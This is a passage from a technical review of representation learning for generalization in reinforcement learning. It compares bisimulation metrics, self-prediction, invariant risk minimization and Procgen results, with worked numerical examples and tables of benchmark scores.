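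Reward prediction is also worth keeping because it can preserve task-relevant features that self-prediction does not. If the lamp that switches the reward on and off changes at random, self-prediction gives the encoder no reason to represent it, because the lamp's next state is unpredictable and affects nothing else in the encoding. An encoder that had lost the lamp could still have a perfect denoising factor. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) identifies such features, which are relevant to the task but outside the agent's control, as the specific case where self-prediction and bisimulation conflict.

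### Noise that can be predicted

The noise in the isolated comparison was new at every step, which favors self-prediction. Such noise doesn't help predict the next value, so recording it doesn't lower an encoder's prediction loss. Real distractions usually persist from one step to the next. If each noise value has correlation ρ with the one before, the unpredictable share of its variance is 1 − ρ². That share is 100% for fresh noise and about 2% at ρ = 0.99. It is zero for the frame number of a looping video, so an encoder can keep the frame number without adding to its prediction loss.

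*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* tested a bisimulation loss in a two-dimensional maze with five noise variables, which were independent over time in one version and correlated over time in another. The representation picked up the correlated noise, which the paper attributes to the predictive dynamics model used in training. That criticism applies at least as strongly to self-prediction. DeepMDP's good scores with grey video don't rule this problem out, since an agent can score well there without filtering anything. The finding that self-prediction removes more noise is therefore well supported for unpredictable noise but much less certain for video.

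### Losses in use and the exact metric

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their study mostly covers locomotion and uses one base algorithm. A metric loss might contribute more with discrete actions or a different base algorithm.

The other limit is that all five methods approximate on-policy distances, so the results are not evidence against the exact metric, which provably ignores exogenous noise. One reason the approximations differ from the exact metric is that the agent's memory holds rewards earned by older policies. Suppose the robot used to walk away from a nearby ball and now touches it. The memory may hold two images of the same position, one from each period, with different video frames behind the robot and recorded rewards of 0 and 1. The current policy would earn the same reward from both, but the loss uses the recorded rewards, which differ by 1, and so pushes the encodings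 apart.

Better approximations may close some of these gaps. The five methods did not include entangled bisimulation, which improved on DrQ with unseen videos, or the revised metric of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Both are worth testing in the isolated setting. Until then, blaming the approximations rather than the theory is a fair defence of bisimulation as a definition, but a weak defence of the losses used in practice.

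### Aiming for the relation instead of the distance

VIBES, the world model that trains no distances, is the best result for bisimulation, but it also supports the critics of bisimulation metrics. Freed and colleagues argue that earlier methods fail because their approximate distances need not correspond to any bisimulation relation. VIBES aims to learn the relation itself, and even without its adversary, it far outscored DBC on the Distracting Control Suite.

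Apart from its added noise and the world model around it, that reduced version is close to DeepMDP with normalization, the combination that caught up with SimSR. This seems to support the fourth view, but it can also be read as support for the second, because the reduced version's two prediction losses correspond to the conditions of the bisimulation relation.

The two views differ on what removes the distraction. Suppose an encoder predicts reward and its own next output perfectly, and gives two observations the same encoding. For any action, both observations must then have the same reward and the same distribution over next encodings, which makes them bisimilar. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) likewise concludes that a model trained on these two objectives cannot merge observations that are not bisimilar. But the model doesn't have to merge bisimilar observations,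 since an encoder that copies the entire image also meets both objectives. A metric loss pulls bisimilar observations together, so in theory it should provide the merging that prediction doesn't require.

The bisimulation loss mostly fails to remove distractions in practice, so something else must be removing the noise. In a commentary on their study, Luo and colleagues suggest that an encoding with fewer numbers than the observation forces the encoder to compress. This can be only part of the explanation, because the encoder in their walking task has 50 outputs for 56 inputs (24 measurements and 32 noise values), so it can keep nearly all of its input.

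VIBES relies on a tighter bottleneck, the noise added to its encodings. If the encodings could be any length, the encoder could make them 100 times longer and the noise would hardly matter. Normalization prevents this by fixing their length at 1, so here it helps limit how much information they can carry.

The adversary's 95-point gain is statistically significant (p = 0.002), although only two of the six tasks show a significant difference individually. The adversary works by making the encoder keep information, so its gain is better evidence that bisimulation is a good guide to what an encoder must retain than that a bisimulation objective removes distractions.

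Freed and colleagues did not report how much background the reduced version keeps, or how VIBES performs without the bottleneck. If the reduced version filtered out as much background as the full version, and neither filtered it out without the bottleneck, the removal of distractions could be attributed to compression.

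## Do invariance penalties find invariant features?

Invariance penalties, like metric losses, may not remove what they are meant to remove. The best-known penalty comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires a single predictor on top of the encoder to be optimal in every training environment. The alternative is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which have an easier problem than agents because the correct answer for each image never changes.

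### Spurious features can cancel out

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* analyses IRM with unlimited data from each environment. The label y is +1 or −1. Some features depend on the label in the same way everywhere, while d spurious features have averages that change with the environment. The input is a linear mixture of all these features, and the encoder is linear too. Apart from special coincidences, the paper proves two results:

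- With more than d training environments, every encoder that meets IRM's condition ignores the spurious features, unless its predictions are trivial.
- With d or fewer, some encoder uses spurious features, meets the condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM prefers it.

Suppose two spurious features, u and v, each have a variance of 1. When y is +1, they average 2 and 1 in the first room, and 1 and 2 in the second. When y is −1, the signs flip. Each feature alone is more informative in one room than in the other, so IRM can reject it. But the sum u + v averages 3 in both rooms and has a variance of 2, so its best weight in a logistic classifier is 2 × 3/2 = 3 in both. A classifier that uses only this sum is right 98% of the time in training, but wrong 98% of the time in a new room where the averages are −2 and −1.

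A third training room with averages of 2 and 2 would expose the sum, whose best weight there is 4. A third room with averages of 3 and 0 would not, because the sum still averages 3. Adding environments therefore helps only if they differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make this precise for a similar linear model. If k of the n input dimensions are invariant, there are E environments, and D measures how differently they shift the spurious features, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

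k(n − k) / (E · D²).

Halving D therefore has the same effect as removing three quarters of the environments. The formula also assumes that the environments shift every spurious direction, which requires more environments than spurious dimensions. A video background can have thousands of dimensions, but Zhang and colleagues trained their agents in only two or three environments.

Even varied data may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a certain search problem is hard on average. This is a worst-case result. In their synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

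### Invariance that ends at the edge of the data

Neural networks are not linear, and for them *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a failure that does not depend on counting environments. Draw a ball around the centre of each group of training data, large enough to contain almost all of it. Inside the balls, let the encoder return only the invariant features. Outside them, let it return everything. If ε > 1 sets the size of the balls, the share of training data outside them is at most

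exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε at 1.5, the share of training inputs outside the balls is less than one in ten trillion. The penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so the encoder would be indistinguishable from a truly invariant one on any realistic dataset. But in a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained without the penalty. If the spurious links also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on about 97% of inputs.

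The theorem shows that such an encoder exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. A network would have to learn a sharp boundary around its training data, and nothing in the objective rewards this. The objection also applies to any method that evaluates an encoder only on training data, including the bisimulation losses. It's a good reason not to treat a small penalty as proof of invariance, but a weaker reason to expect IRM to fail in practice.

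### The practical penalty checks too little

IRM's practical penalty checks only whether scaling all the predictions would reduce the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* uses a simplified version of the coloured-digit problem to show what this check can miss. The label is +1 or −1, and shape does not match it 10% of the time. Colour does not match it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test.

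Let a be the prediction when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b the prediction when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. The predictions for the opposite images are −a and −b. If colour disagrees with the label with probability β, the penalty under squared error is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

The invariant solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. But the equation is also solved by a ≈ 0.956 and b ≈ 0.294, which depends heavily on colour. In the first environment, the best predictions would be 0.946 and 0.385, so a is slightly too high and b is too low. Scaling both up would increase the first error and reduce the second, and the two effects cancel exactly. IRM's full condition would reject this predictor, because the best predictions in the second environment are different (0.929 and 0.5).

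More environments of this kind don't help. Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a solution that works for two values of β works for all values. The table shows each predictor's loss, which is half its mean squared error.

| Predictor | a | b | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
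| Full IRM condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this example, the practical penalty gives worse test results than no penalty, and strengthening it makes the predictor depend more on colour. But this depends on the numbers used. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original problem, where colour is more reliable than shape during training, the practical penalty selects the invariant predictor.

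The failure was less dramatic in experiments with real networks. Over 100 runs with random settings, IRM's penalty clearly beat ordinary training on the original problem and roughly tied with it on the new one.

Sampling error causes a separate problem. In an example with three environments where the scaling condition had to hold exactly, changing the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point left "always predict 0" as the solution. The penalty therefore has to be weak enough to tolerate noise and strong enough to affect the solution, and the paper identifies no principled way to set it.

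### What a stronger penalty does

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive how much weight a simple model gives a feature as the penalty grows. In their model, the prediction multiplies the feature by an encoder weight w and an output weight θ. The final weight has size

|wθ| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂v))) / (m + λ₄v).

Here a is how strongly the feature is linked to the label, v is how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments, m is the curvature of the loss, and μ is the strength of weight decay, a standard term that keeps weights small. λ₂ controls a penalty on w², and λ₄ controls a penalty on (wθ)².

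With a = 0.5, v = 1, m = 1 and μ = 0.1, the feature's weight is 0.4 without a penalty. Raising λ₂ to 2.4 removes the feature. Raising λ₄ to 9 reduces the weight to 0.04, and no finite λ₄ brings it to zero. Wang and colleagues find that IRM acts mainly like the λ₄ penalty, so it shrinks a shortcut without eliminating it. At high strengths, IRM's other terms can make the weight drop suddenly or rise again.

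Methods that match the average features across environments act like the first penalty, and can remove a shortcut at a finite penalty strength. But they can also remove true causes, as Zhang and colleagues' classifier can. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic tests, penalties began to damage useful features at lower strengths with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192.

Two recent papers address specific faults in invariance penalties. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that IRM's penalty can stay small on similar training environments even when the encoder relies on spurious features, and proposes extrapolating beyond the training distributions. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) examines a penalty on the variance of losses across environments. If the loss is 0.1 in an environment with reliable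 supervision and 0.5 in one with noisy supervision, the average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04, so a penalty weight of 10 gives an objective of 0.7. Training can lower this objective to 0.5 by raising the first loss to 0.3, which only makes the model worse. The paper's fix is to treat the reliable environment's loss as a constant inside the penalty, so that training can reduce the penalty only by lowering the noisy environment's loss.

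### Comparisons with ordinary training

The most influential comparison is now dated, but it set the standard for later ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine methods on seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time for testing and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

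Even with equal tuning, researchers still have to choose among the 20 settings without looking at the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing. The table shows average accuracy in the test environments.

| Data for choosing the settings | Coloured digits: ERM | Coloured digits: IRM | All datasets: ERM | All datasets: IRM | All datasets: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
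| Held-back images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| One whole training environment at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. IRM came out ahead overall only with access to test data, and its lead came entirely from the coloured digits dataset. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0, compared with 70.7 for ordinary training.

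The coloured digits also show why selection is hard. When the hidden environment is the one with the reversed colours, colour helps in every environment available for choosing the settings, so both legitimate procedures favour networks that use colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing IRM's settings partly by test accuracy. Their result therefore shows that the penalty can find a good predictor, but not that someone without test data would have recognised it.

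The baseline was also strong. On the five datasets without digits, it used a large pretrained network and random crops, flips and colour changes, which are close to the fourth view's method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. This works if the alterations happen to break the spurious link.

Newer results are mostly similar. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat ordinary training overall. The best gain was 0.8 percentage points, and several objectives did significantly worse. However, *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.4% from searching early in training for weights at which the environments' gradients agree. Adding this search to IRM made IRM considerably worse. Pretraining makes small gains hard to interpret.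 *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the standard procedure may leak information about the test environment, and *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether apparent progress reflects stronger pretrained networks.

### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

Defenders of invariance reply that most of these benchmarks never test it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test of reliance on spurious features needs a shift that makes those features harmful. Replacing photographs with cartoons may make the old shortcuts less useful without making them misleading. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a harmful shift in chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed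 lungs show a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis, so a classifier that looks for the tube can miss untreated patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues check whether models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment. If they do, the benchmark probably doesn't penalize models for using shortcuts. Most of the leading datasets show this pattern. Averaging over the whole test set can also hide failures caused by shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of test images on which the relationship reverses, even though it is positive overall.

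This objection is a convincing reason not to judge invariance by the 2020 averages, but it does not show that penalties outperform ordinary training on better benchmarks. The coloured digits contain exactly the required reversal, and IRM still tied with ordinary training there when its settings were chosen using held-out training images.

Penalties do help in some cases where the shortcut stops working. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculates the worst-case risk on coloured digits if the rule for assigning colours changes. This risk was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for group DRO (which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss), and 0.65 for IRM. IRM's improvement is large, but if the risk is read as an error rate, 0.65 is still worse than guessing.

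Zhou and colleagues ran more practical tests on two datasets of photographs. The task is to predict hair colour in one, where gender is the shortcut, and the type of bird in the other, where the background is the shortcut. The table shows each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Dataset and shortcut | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, strong shortcut | 76 | 82 | 85 |
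| Hair colour, weak shortcut | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Bird type, strong shortcut | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| Bird type, weak shortcut | 84 | 86 | 87 |

IRM gains six points over ordinary training when the shortcut is strong, but the simpler reweighting method gains more. When the shortcut is weak, all three methods score higher and IRM's lead shrinks. Zhou and colleagues present these weak-shortcut rows as evidence that more diverse environments help, but the higher scores probably come mostly from having less of a shortcut to learn. On coloured digits, IRM also led by seven points when the environments did not differ, although under their theory it needs those differences to work. Some of its benefit must therefore come from something other than comparing environments.

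Invariance penalties may also help in only a narrow range of cases. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the coloured digits. When the added environment kept the usual link between colour and label, the standard methods still failed on the reversed environment. When the added environment reversed the colours, the gap between the worst and typical results shrank greatly. A penalty is most useful between these cases, when the link between a feature and the label varies enough to show that it is spurious but not enough for ordinary training to stop relying on it.

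### What changes for an agent

An agent's data depend on its policy, so the environments change during training. In adversarial imitation, this can make a shortcut worse. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward for fooling it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) points out that the discriminator often uses spurious features. The agent then changes its behaviour to match those features, which moves its data further from the expert's. As a remedy, the paper applies IRM's penalty to the discriminator.

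Values cause a deeper problem, because even a true cause of reward can fail an invariance test. The relation between reward and its direct causes is stable, as Sonar and colleagues assume, but return also depends on how well the agent behaves. Suppose the robot starts ten steps from the ball and the discount factor is 0.99. In a familiar room it walks straight to the ball, and the return is about 0.90. In a room where the scenery confuses it, it takes 100 steps, and the return is about 0.37. The same distance predicts different returns in the two rooms, so a penalty on the critic discourages the encoder from using distance. The returns match once the robot does equally well in both rooms, but the penalty makes that harder to achieve.

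The critic also learns from its own estimates. If it mistakenly adds 0.01 to the value for every frame of video that has passed, its value for the next observation contains the same mistake, and so does the training target. In the target, this error grows by 0.99 × 0.01 per frame in both rooms, even if the video runs at different speeds. The mistake therefore looks partly invariant, and it shrinks by only 1% with each full update. A penalty on predicting immediate reward avoids both problems, but predicting reward alone does not train the encoder to keep everything that matters later.

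A perfectly invariant critic does not force the actor to be invariant. In Zhang and colleagues' cart-pole test, the IRM baseline penalized only the critic. During training, the true measurement and its rescaled copy imply almost the same action, so the critic gives nearly the same score to an actor that uses the copy as to one that uses the original. A shared encoder reduces this risk if it has removed the copy. Penalizing only the critic could therefore have contributed to the baseline's poor result, along with any weakness in the penalty itself.

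Computing the penalties also requires a label for the environment each observation came from. A robot moving through a house receives no such labels. A level generator can supply them, but with hundreds of levels, a training batch may contain only a few steps from each, and IRM is sensitive to the sampling noise that results.

Direct tests on agents are few and small. Besides the cart-pole test and Sonar and colleagues' invariant policies, the main evidence comes from learning rewards from demonstrations. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) added an IRM-style penalty to reward learning, and policies trained on the resulting rewards did better when conditions changed. But the right penalty strength depended strongly on the data and environment, and the paper offers no automatic way to find it.

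An agent's designer could choose the penalty's strength by holding out one of the training rooms and measuring return there. But if the video starts at its first frame in every room, an agent that uses the video as a clock will do well in the held-out room too. The designer would need a room where the clock fails, such as one where the video starts at a random frame. Adding that room to the training set might solve the problem without a penalty.

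## Do the gains carry over to procedurally generated levels?

Most of the evidence for invariance and bisimulation methods comes from tests that change the background but not the task. Procgen is a harder test because its unseen levels have new layouts as well as new artwork.

### How the gap shrinks as levels are added

In the Procgen game Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes ranging from 3-by-3 to 25-by-25 squares. In Heist, the agent must collect coloured keys and open the matching locks to reach a gem. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses among 15 actions.

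Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and unseen levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum. Larger networks also helped, while a small network often used for Atari games almost completely failed to train.

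To combine the games into one score, Cobbe and colleagues normalize each return R:

normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is roughly the best possible score. In the easy version of CoinRun, these are 5 and 10, so a return of 8.3 normalizes to (8.3 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.66.

### Bisimulation methods on unseen levels

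The broadest test of bisimulation methods on Procgen comes from Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*. They trained each agent on 200 easy levels per game for 8 million steps, with ten runs per method. The table shows their scores on unseen levels, converted to the normalized scale and averaged over the 16 games.

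| Method | Average normalized return (%) | Games with a higher score than PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 27 | 13 |
| PPO | 24 | – |
| PPO with CURL | 24 | 8 |
| DAAC | 21 | 6 |
| PPO with DBC | 13 | 1 |
| PPO with policy similarity embeddings, good policies | 10 | 1 |
| PPO with policy similarity embeddings, random policies | 8 | 3 |

CTRL is Mazoure and colleagues' own method, and DAAC trains separate networks for policy and value. Adding Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) to PPO nearly halved the average score. It raised the score only in Heist, from 2.7 to 3.3. That improvement means little, because *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports that random actions averaged 3.15 on unseen Heist levels.

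Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Keshari's PPO agents also trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels, but they averaged 18.4 on the shooting game StarPilot, while Mazoure and colleagues report 4.7 for PPO. Comparisons within the table are safer, though DBC might have done better with other settings or a longer run.

Policy similarity embeddings did even worse, although they had greatly improved results in the jumping task. Mazoure and colleagues suspect the measure of policy similarity suits Procgen poorly. One possible reason is that many of the 15 actions duplicate one another. Keshari counts only 4 to 11 distinct actions per game, and in the digging game Miner, three actions move the agent left. Agarwal and colleagues compare action probabilities, so two policies that move left using different actions would count as completely different.

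CTRL takes the idea of similar behaviour from bisimulation but leaves out rewards. It works in three steps:

1. Sample some time steps from each recorded episode, and combine the encodings and actions at those steps into a summary of the episode.
2. Group similar summaries into clusters.
3. Train the encoder to make summaries predictable from those in neighbouring clusters.

In CTRL, reinforcement learning trains only the small policy network on top of the encoder. Reward still affects the encoder indirectly, because the policy determines which episodes the agent records. Mazoure and colleagues relate the clusters to a bisimulation metric without rewards, but the link is loose, since the exact metric is zero everywhere without rewards. CTRL's success is therefore better evidence for grouping similar behaviour than for bisimulation.

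### Why value can be the wrong thing to preserve

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) offers an explanation that may also apply to DBC. It compares two levels of Ninja, a game in which the agent jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom worth 10 points. The opening screens are equivalent apart from their artwork, and the agent should move right in both. But a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens have values of 9.76 and 9.51.

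The visible layout doesn't show how long each level is, so the network has to recognize the levels by their artwork to predict both values correctly. The features it learns for this are useless in a new level, but the policy receives them too when it shares an encoder with the value function. In line with this, Raileanu and Fergus found that PPO agents trained on more levels had higher test scores but predicted value less accurately.

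A bisimulation metric has the same problem. It bounds differences in value, so it must assign the two opening screens a nonzero distance, and an encoder can match that distance only by using the artwork. The metric is correct to separate the screens because the levels have different futures. But with few training levels, training the encoder to match these distances encourages memorization of those levels.

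Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They added MICo, the metric loss based on sampled transitions, to PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen. In most cases, the actor's encoding then contained more information about value and about which training level the agent was in, and scores generally fell. In the one exception, PPO's actor also learned to predict advantages (how much better an action is than the policy's average), and adding MICo to the critic sharply improved performance.

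Data augmentation raised both training and test scores for all three algorithms. Predicting the environment's dynamics tended to help the two algorithms that use large training batches, but not PPO.

Garcin and colleagues also give a bound that connects level information to generalization. Let Z be the actor's encoding, L the training level, |L| the number of training levels, and I(Z; L) the information that the encoding carries about the level. If values lie between −D/2 and D/2, then

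training return − return on all levels ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|).

In a game with values between 0 and 10, D is 20. An encoding that perfectly identifies each of 200 levels carries ln 200 ≈ 5.3 units of information, so the bound is about 4.6. With 10,000 levels, the bound falls to 0.86, even if the encoding still identifies every level. To get the same bound with 200 levels, the encoder would have to discard more than 96% of its information about the level.

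It may not be possible to remove all information about the level from an encoding without losing something useful. If some levels require more jumping than others, even an encoding of only the best action contains some information about the level.

### Removing information about elapsed time

Raileanu and Fergus address the problem in two stages. Their first method, DAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and value. The policy network also learns to predict advantages, which depend much less on a level's length than value does. For example, standing still for one step lowers the expected return by about 0.01 in both of the Ninja levels.

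Their second method, IDAAC, adds an adversarial term to DAAC. A classifier D receives the encodings fᵢ and fⱼ of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first observation came earlier. The classifier learns to get the order right, while the policy's encoder learns to minimize

L_E = −½ log D(fᵢ, fⱼ) − ½ log(1 − D(fᵢ, fⱼ)).

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the classifier assigns each order a probability of 0.5, and it rises to 1.20 when the classifier assigns either order a probability of 0.9. Training therefore pushes the encoder to discard information about elapsed time and, with it, about how many steps remain. The method resembles the environment classifier from the first view but needs no environment labels.

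The table shows scores after 25 million steps on 200 easy levels. Raileanu and Fergus express each score relative to PPO, which is set at 100, and average over all 16 games and ten runs.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| PPG (trains policy and value in separate phases) | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| UCB-DrAC (data augmentation) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
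| PLR (level selection) | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| Mixreg (mixes observations) | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| IBAC-SNI (information bottleneck) | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Rand-FM (random convolution) | 87.6 | 78.0 |

IDAAC's adversarial invariance term adds only 1.4 points to DAAC's 62-point lead over PPO, while the standard deviation between runs is about 6 points. IDAAC's success is therefore good evidence for DAAC's design, but almost no evidence that the invariance term helps.

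The limited benefit is not surprising. If a level has the same blue background throughout, the colour does not indicate which observation came first, so the term does not discourage the encoder from using it to recognize the level. The term can also discourage the encoder from keeping useful information. In Heist, the keys shown on screen reveal the order of events, but the agent needs to know which keys it holds to choose the next lock. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that removing information about elapsed time will not help in every problem.

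The size of DAAC's lead should also be treated with some caution, because the scores are relative to PPO and a game in which PPO does badly can have a large effect on the average. Raising the return from 2 to 6 in a single game adds 12.5 points. In Mazoure and colleagues' shorter runs, DAAC scored slightly below PPO on the normalized scale.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the benefit comes from separate networks alone. Raileanu and Fergus argue that simply separating the networks makes training fail, because the policy's training signal is too noisy. In their tests on four games, DAAC did better than a version that predicted value instead of advantages. But Garcin and colleagues found that ordinary PPO did better with separate networks than with a shared one, even when the shared network was four times as large.

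### Uncertainty about an unfamiliar level

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that better representations cannot fully solve the generalization problem. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours the map. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better in a new zoo, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

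An encoder that ignores the colour of the paper might raise the robot's accuracy on new maps from 90% to 98%, which would make the map the better choice again. A good representation can therefore reduce the problem, but it does not determine what the robot should do after misreading a map.

Ghosh and colleagues formalize this with the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent cannot see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the missing information comes from limited experience. Let 𝒟 be the training data and P(M | 𝒟) the probability that M is the true environment, given those data. At the start of each episode, the model draws an environment M from this distribution without telling the agent which one it is. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected test return is

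J(π) = average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M | 𝒟),

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in environment M. The policy with the highest average may take actions that are not optimal in any single M, just as looking through windows is never the best choice in a zoo whose map the robot can read.

Their image-guessing game shows why the policy should change during an episode. The agent sees one picture and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each mistake. Suppose that it considers "shirt" 80% likely and "coat" 20% likely:

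- An ordinary policy always guesses "shirt". If the answer is "coat", it repeats the mistake forever.
- A policy with memory guesses "shirt" and then "coat", making 0.2 mistakes on average.
- The best policy without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It chooses "shirt" two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 mistakes on average.

The picture stays the same between guesses, so its encoding does too. The agent can therefore adapt only if it remembers its earlier guess, no matter how good the encoder is. The invariance and bisimulation losses do not train the agent to adapt this way, but they don't prevent it, since an agent could combine an invariant encoder with memory.

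Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with and without memory performed about equally well on standard Procgen. This weakens the case for adding memory alone, but it does not refute Ghosh and colleagues, because an agent that can memorize all its training levels has little reason to learn how to recover from mistakes.

Their method, LEEP, uses randomness instead of memory. It trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two policies and two actions. If one policy gives "left" 0.9 and the other gives "right" 0.8, the combined policy chooses left 53% of the time and right 47%. If both give "left" 0.9, it chooses left 90% of the time. A penalty discourages the individual policies from departing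 far from the combined one.

With 200 training levels and five runs per game, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO did worse on unseen levels than it had before training, but LEEP did not. Using several policies without the penalty helped less. These results support the argument, but Ghosh and colleagues chose four games in which earlier work had found large generalization gaps, so LEEP's advantage may be smaller in other games.

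Keshari's results show how much randomness in choosing actions can matter. The same trained PPO networks were tested both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The table shows average returns on unseen levels.

| Game | Random actions | Sampled from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
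| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |

In Miner, always taking the most probable action turns a policy that does well into one that does worse than chance, probably because the agent gets stuck repeating a mistake, as in the guessing game. Miner and Heist scores stayed below chance even when Keshari combined duplicate actions, so the low scores do not seem to come only from duplicates splitting the probability of the best move. Randomness hurts in FruitBot and BossFight, so it is not a general remedy. These agents also had relatively little training, so some of the effect may come from policies that had not yet settled on good actions.

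### More levels, better-chosen levels and exploration

Training on more levels reduces the uncertainty itself. It is the most reliable of these remedies on Procgen, but it requires a level generator, which a robot in a real house does not have. Cobbe and colleagues used 10,000 levels, 20 times the usual 500.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) makes better use of a fixed set of levels by returning more often to those from which the agent still seems able to learn. It scores 128.3, well above PPO but below data augmentation and DAAC. An agent could combine PLR's level selection with data augmentation and DAAC's separate networks.

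Varied levels also make it easier to find rewards during training, because the agent can earn its first rewards on easy levels. When Cobbe and colleagues restricted eight of the games to a single hard level each, PPO had an average return of zero after 200 million steps.

Exploration can help at test time too. According to Keshari, Zisselman and colleagues improved generalization on Procgen in 2023 by having the agent take exploratory actions in the test levels. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) applies a similar idea to imitation by having the agent learn from experts who cannot see all the task information and so have to explore. In Maze and Heist, with 20 demonstrations from each of 200 training levels, agents that imitated these experts did better on unseen levels than agents that imitated fully informed experts.

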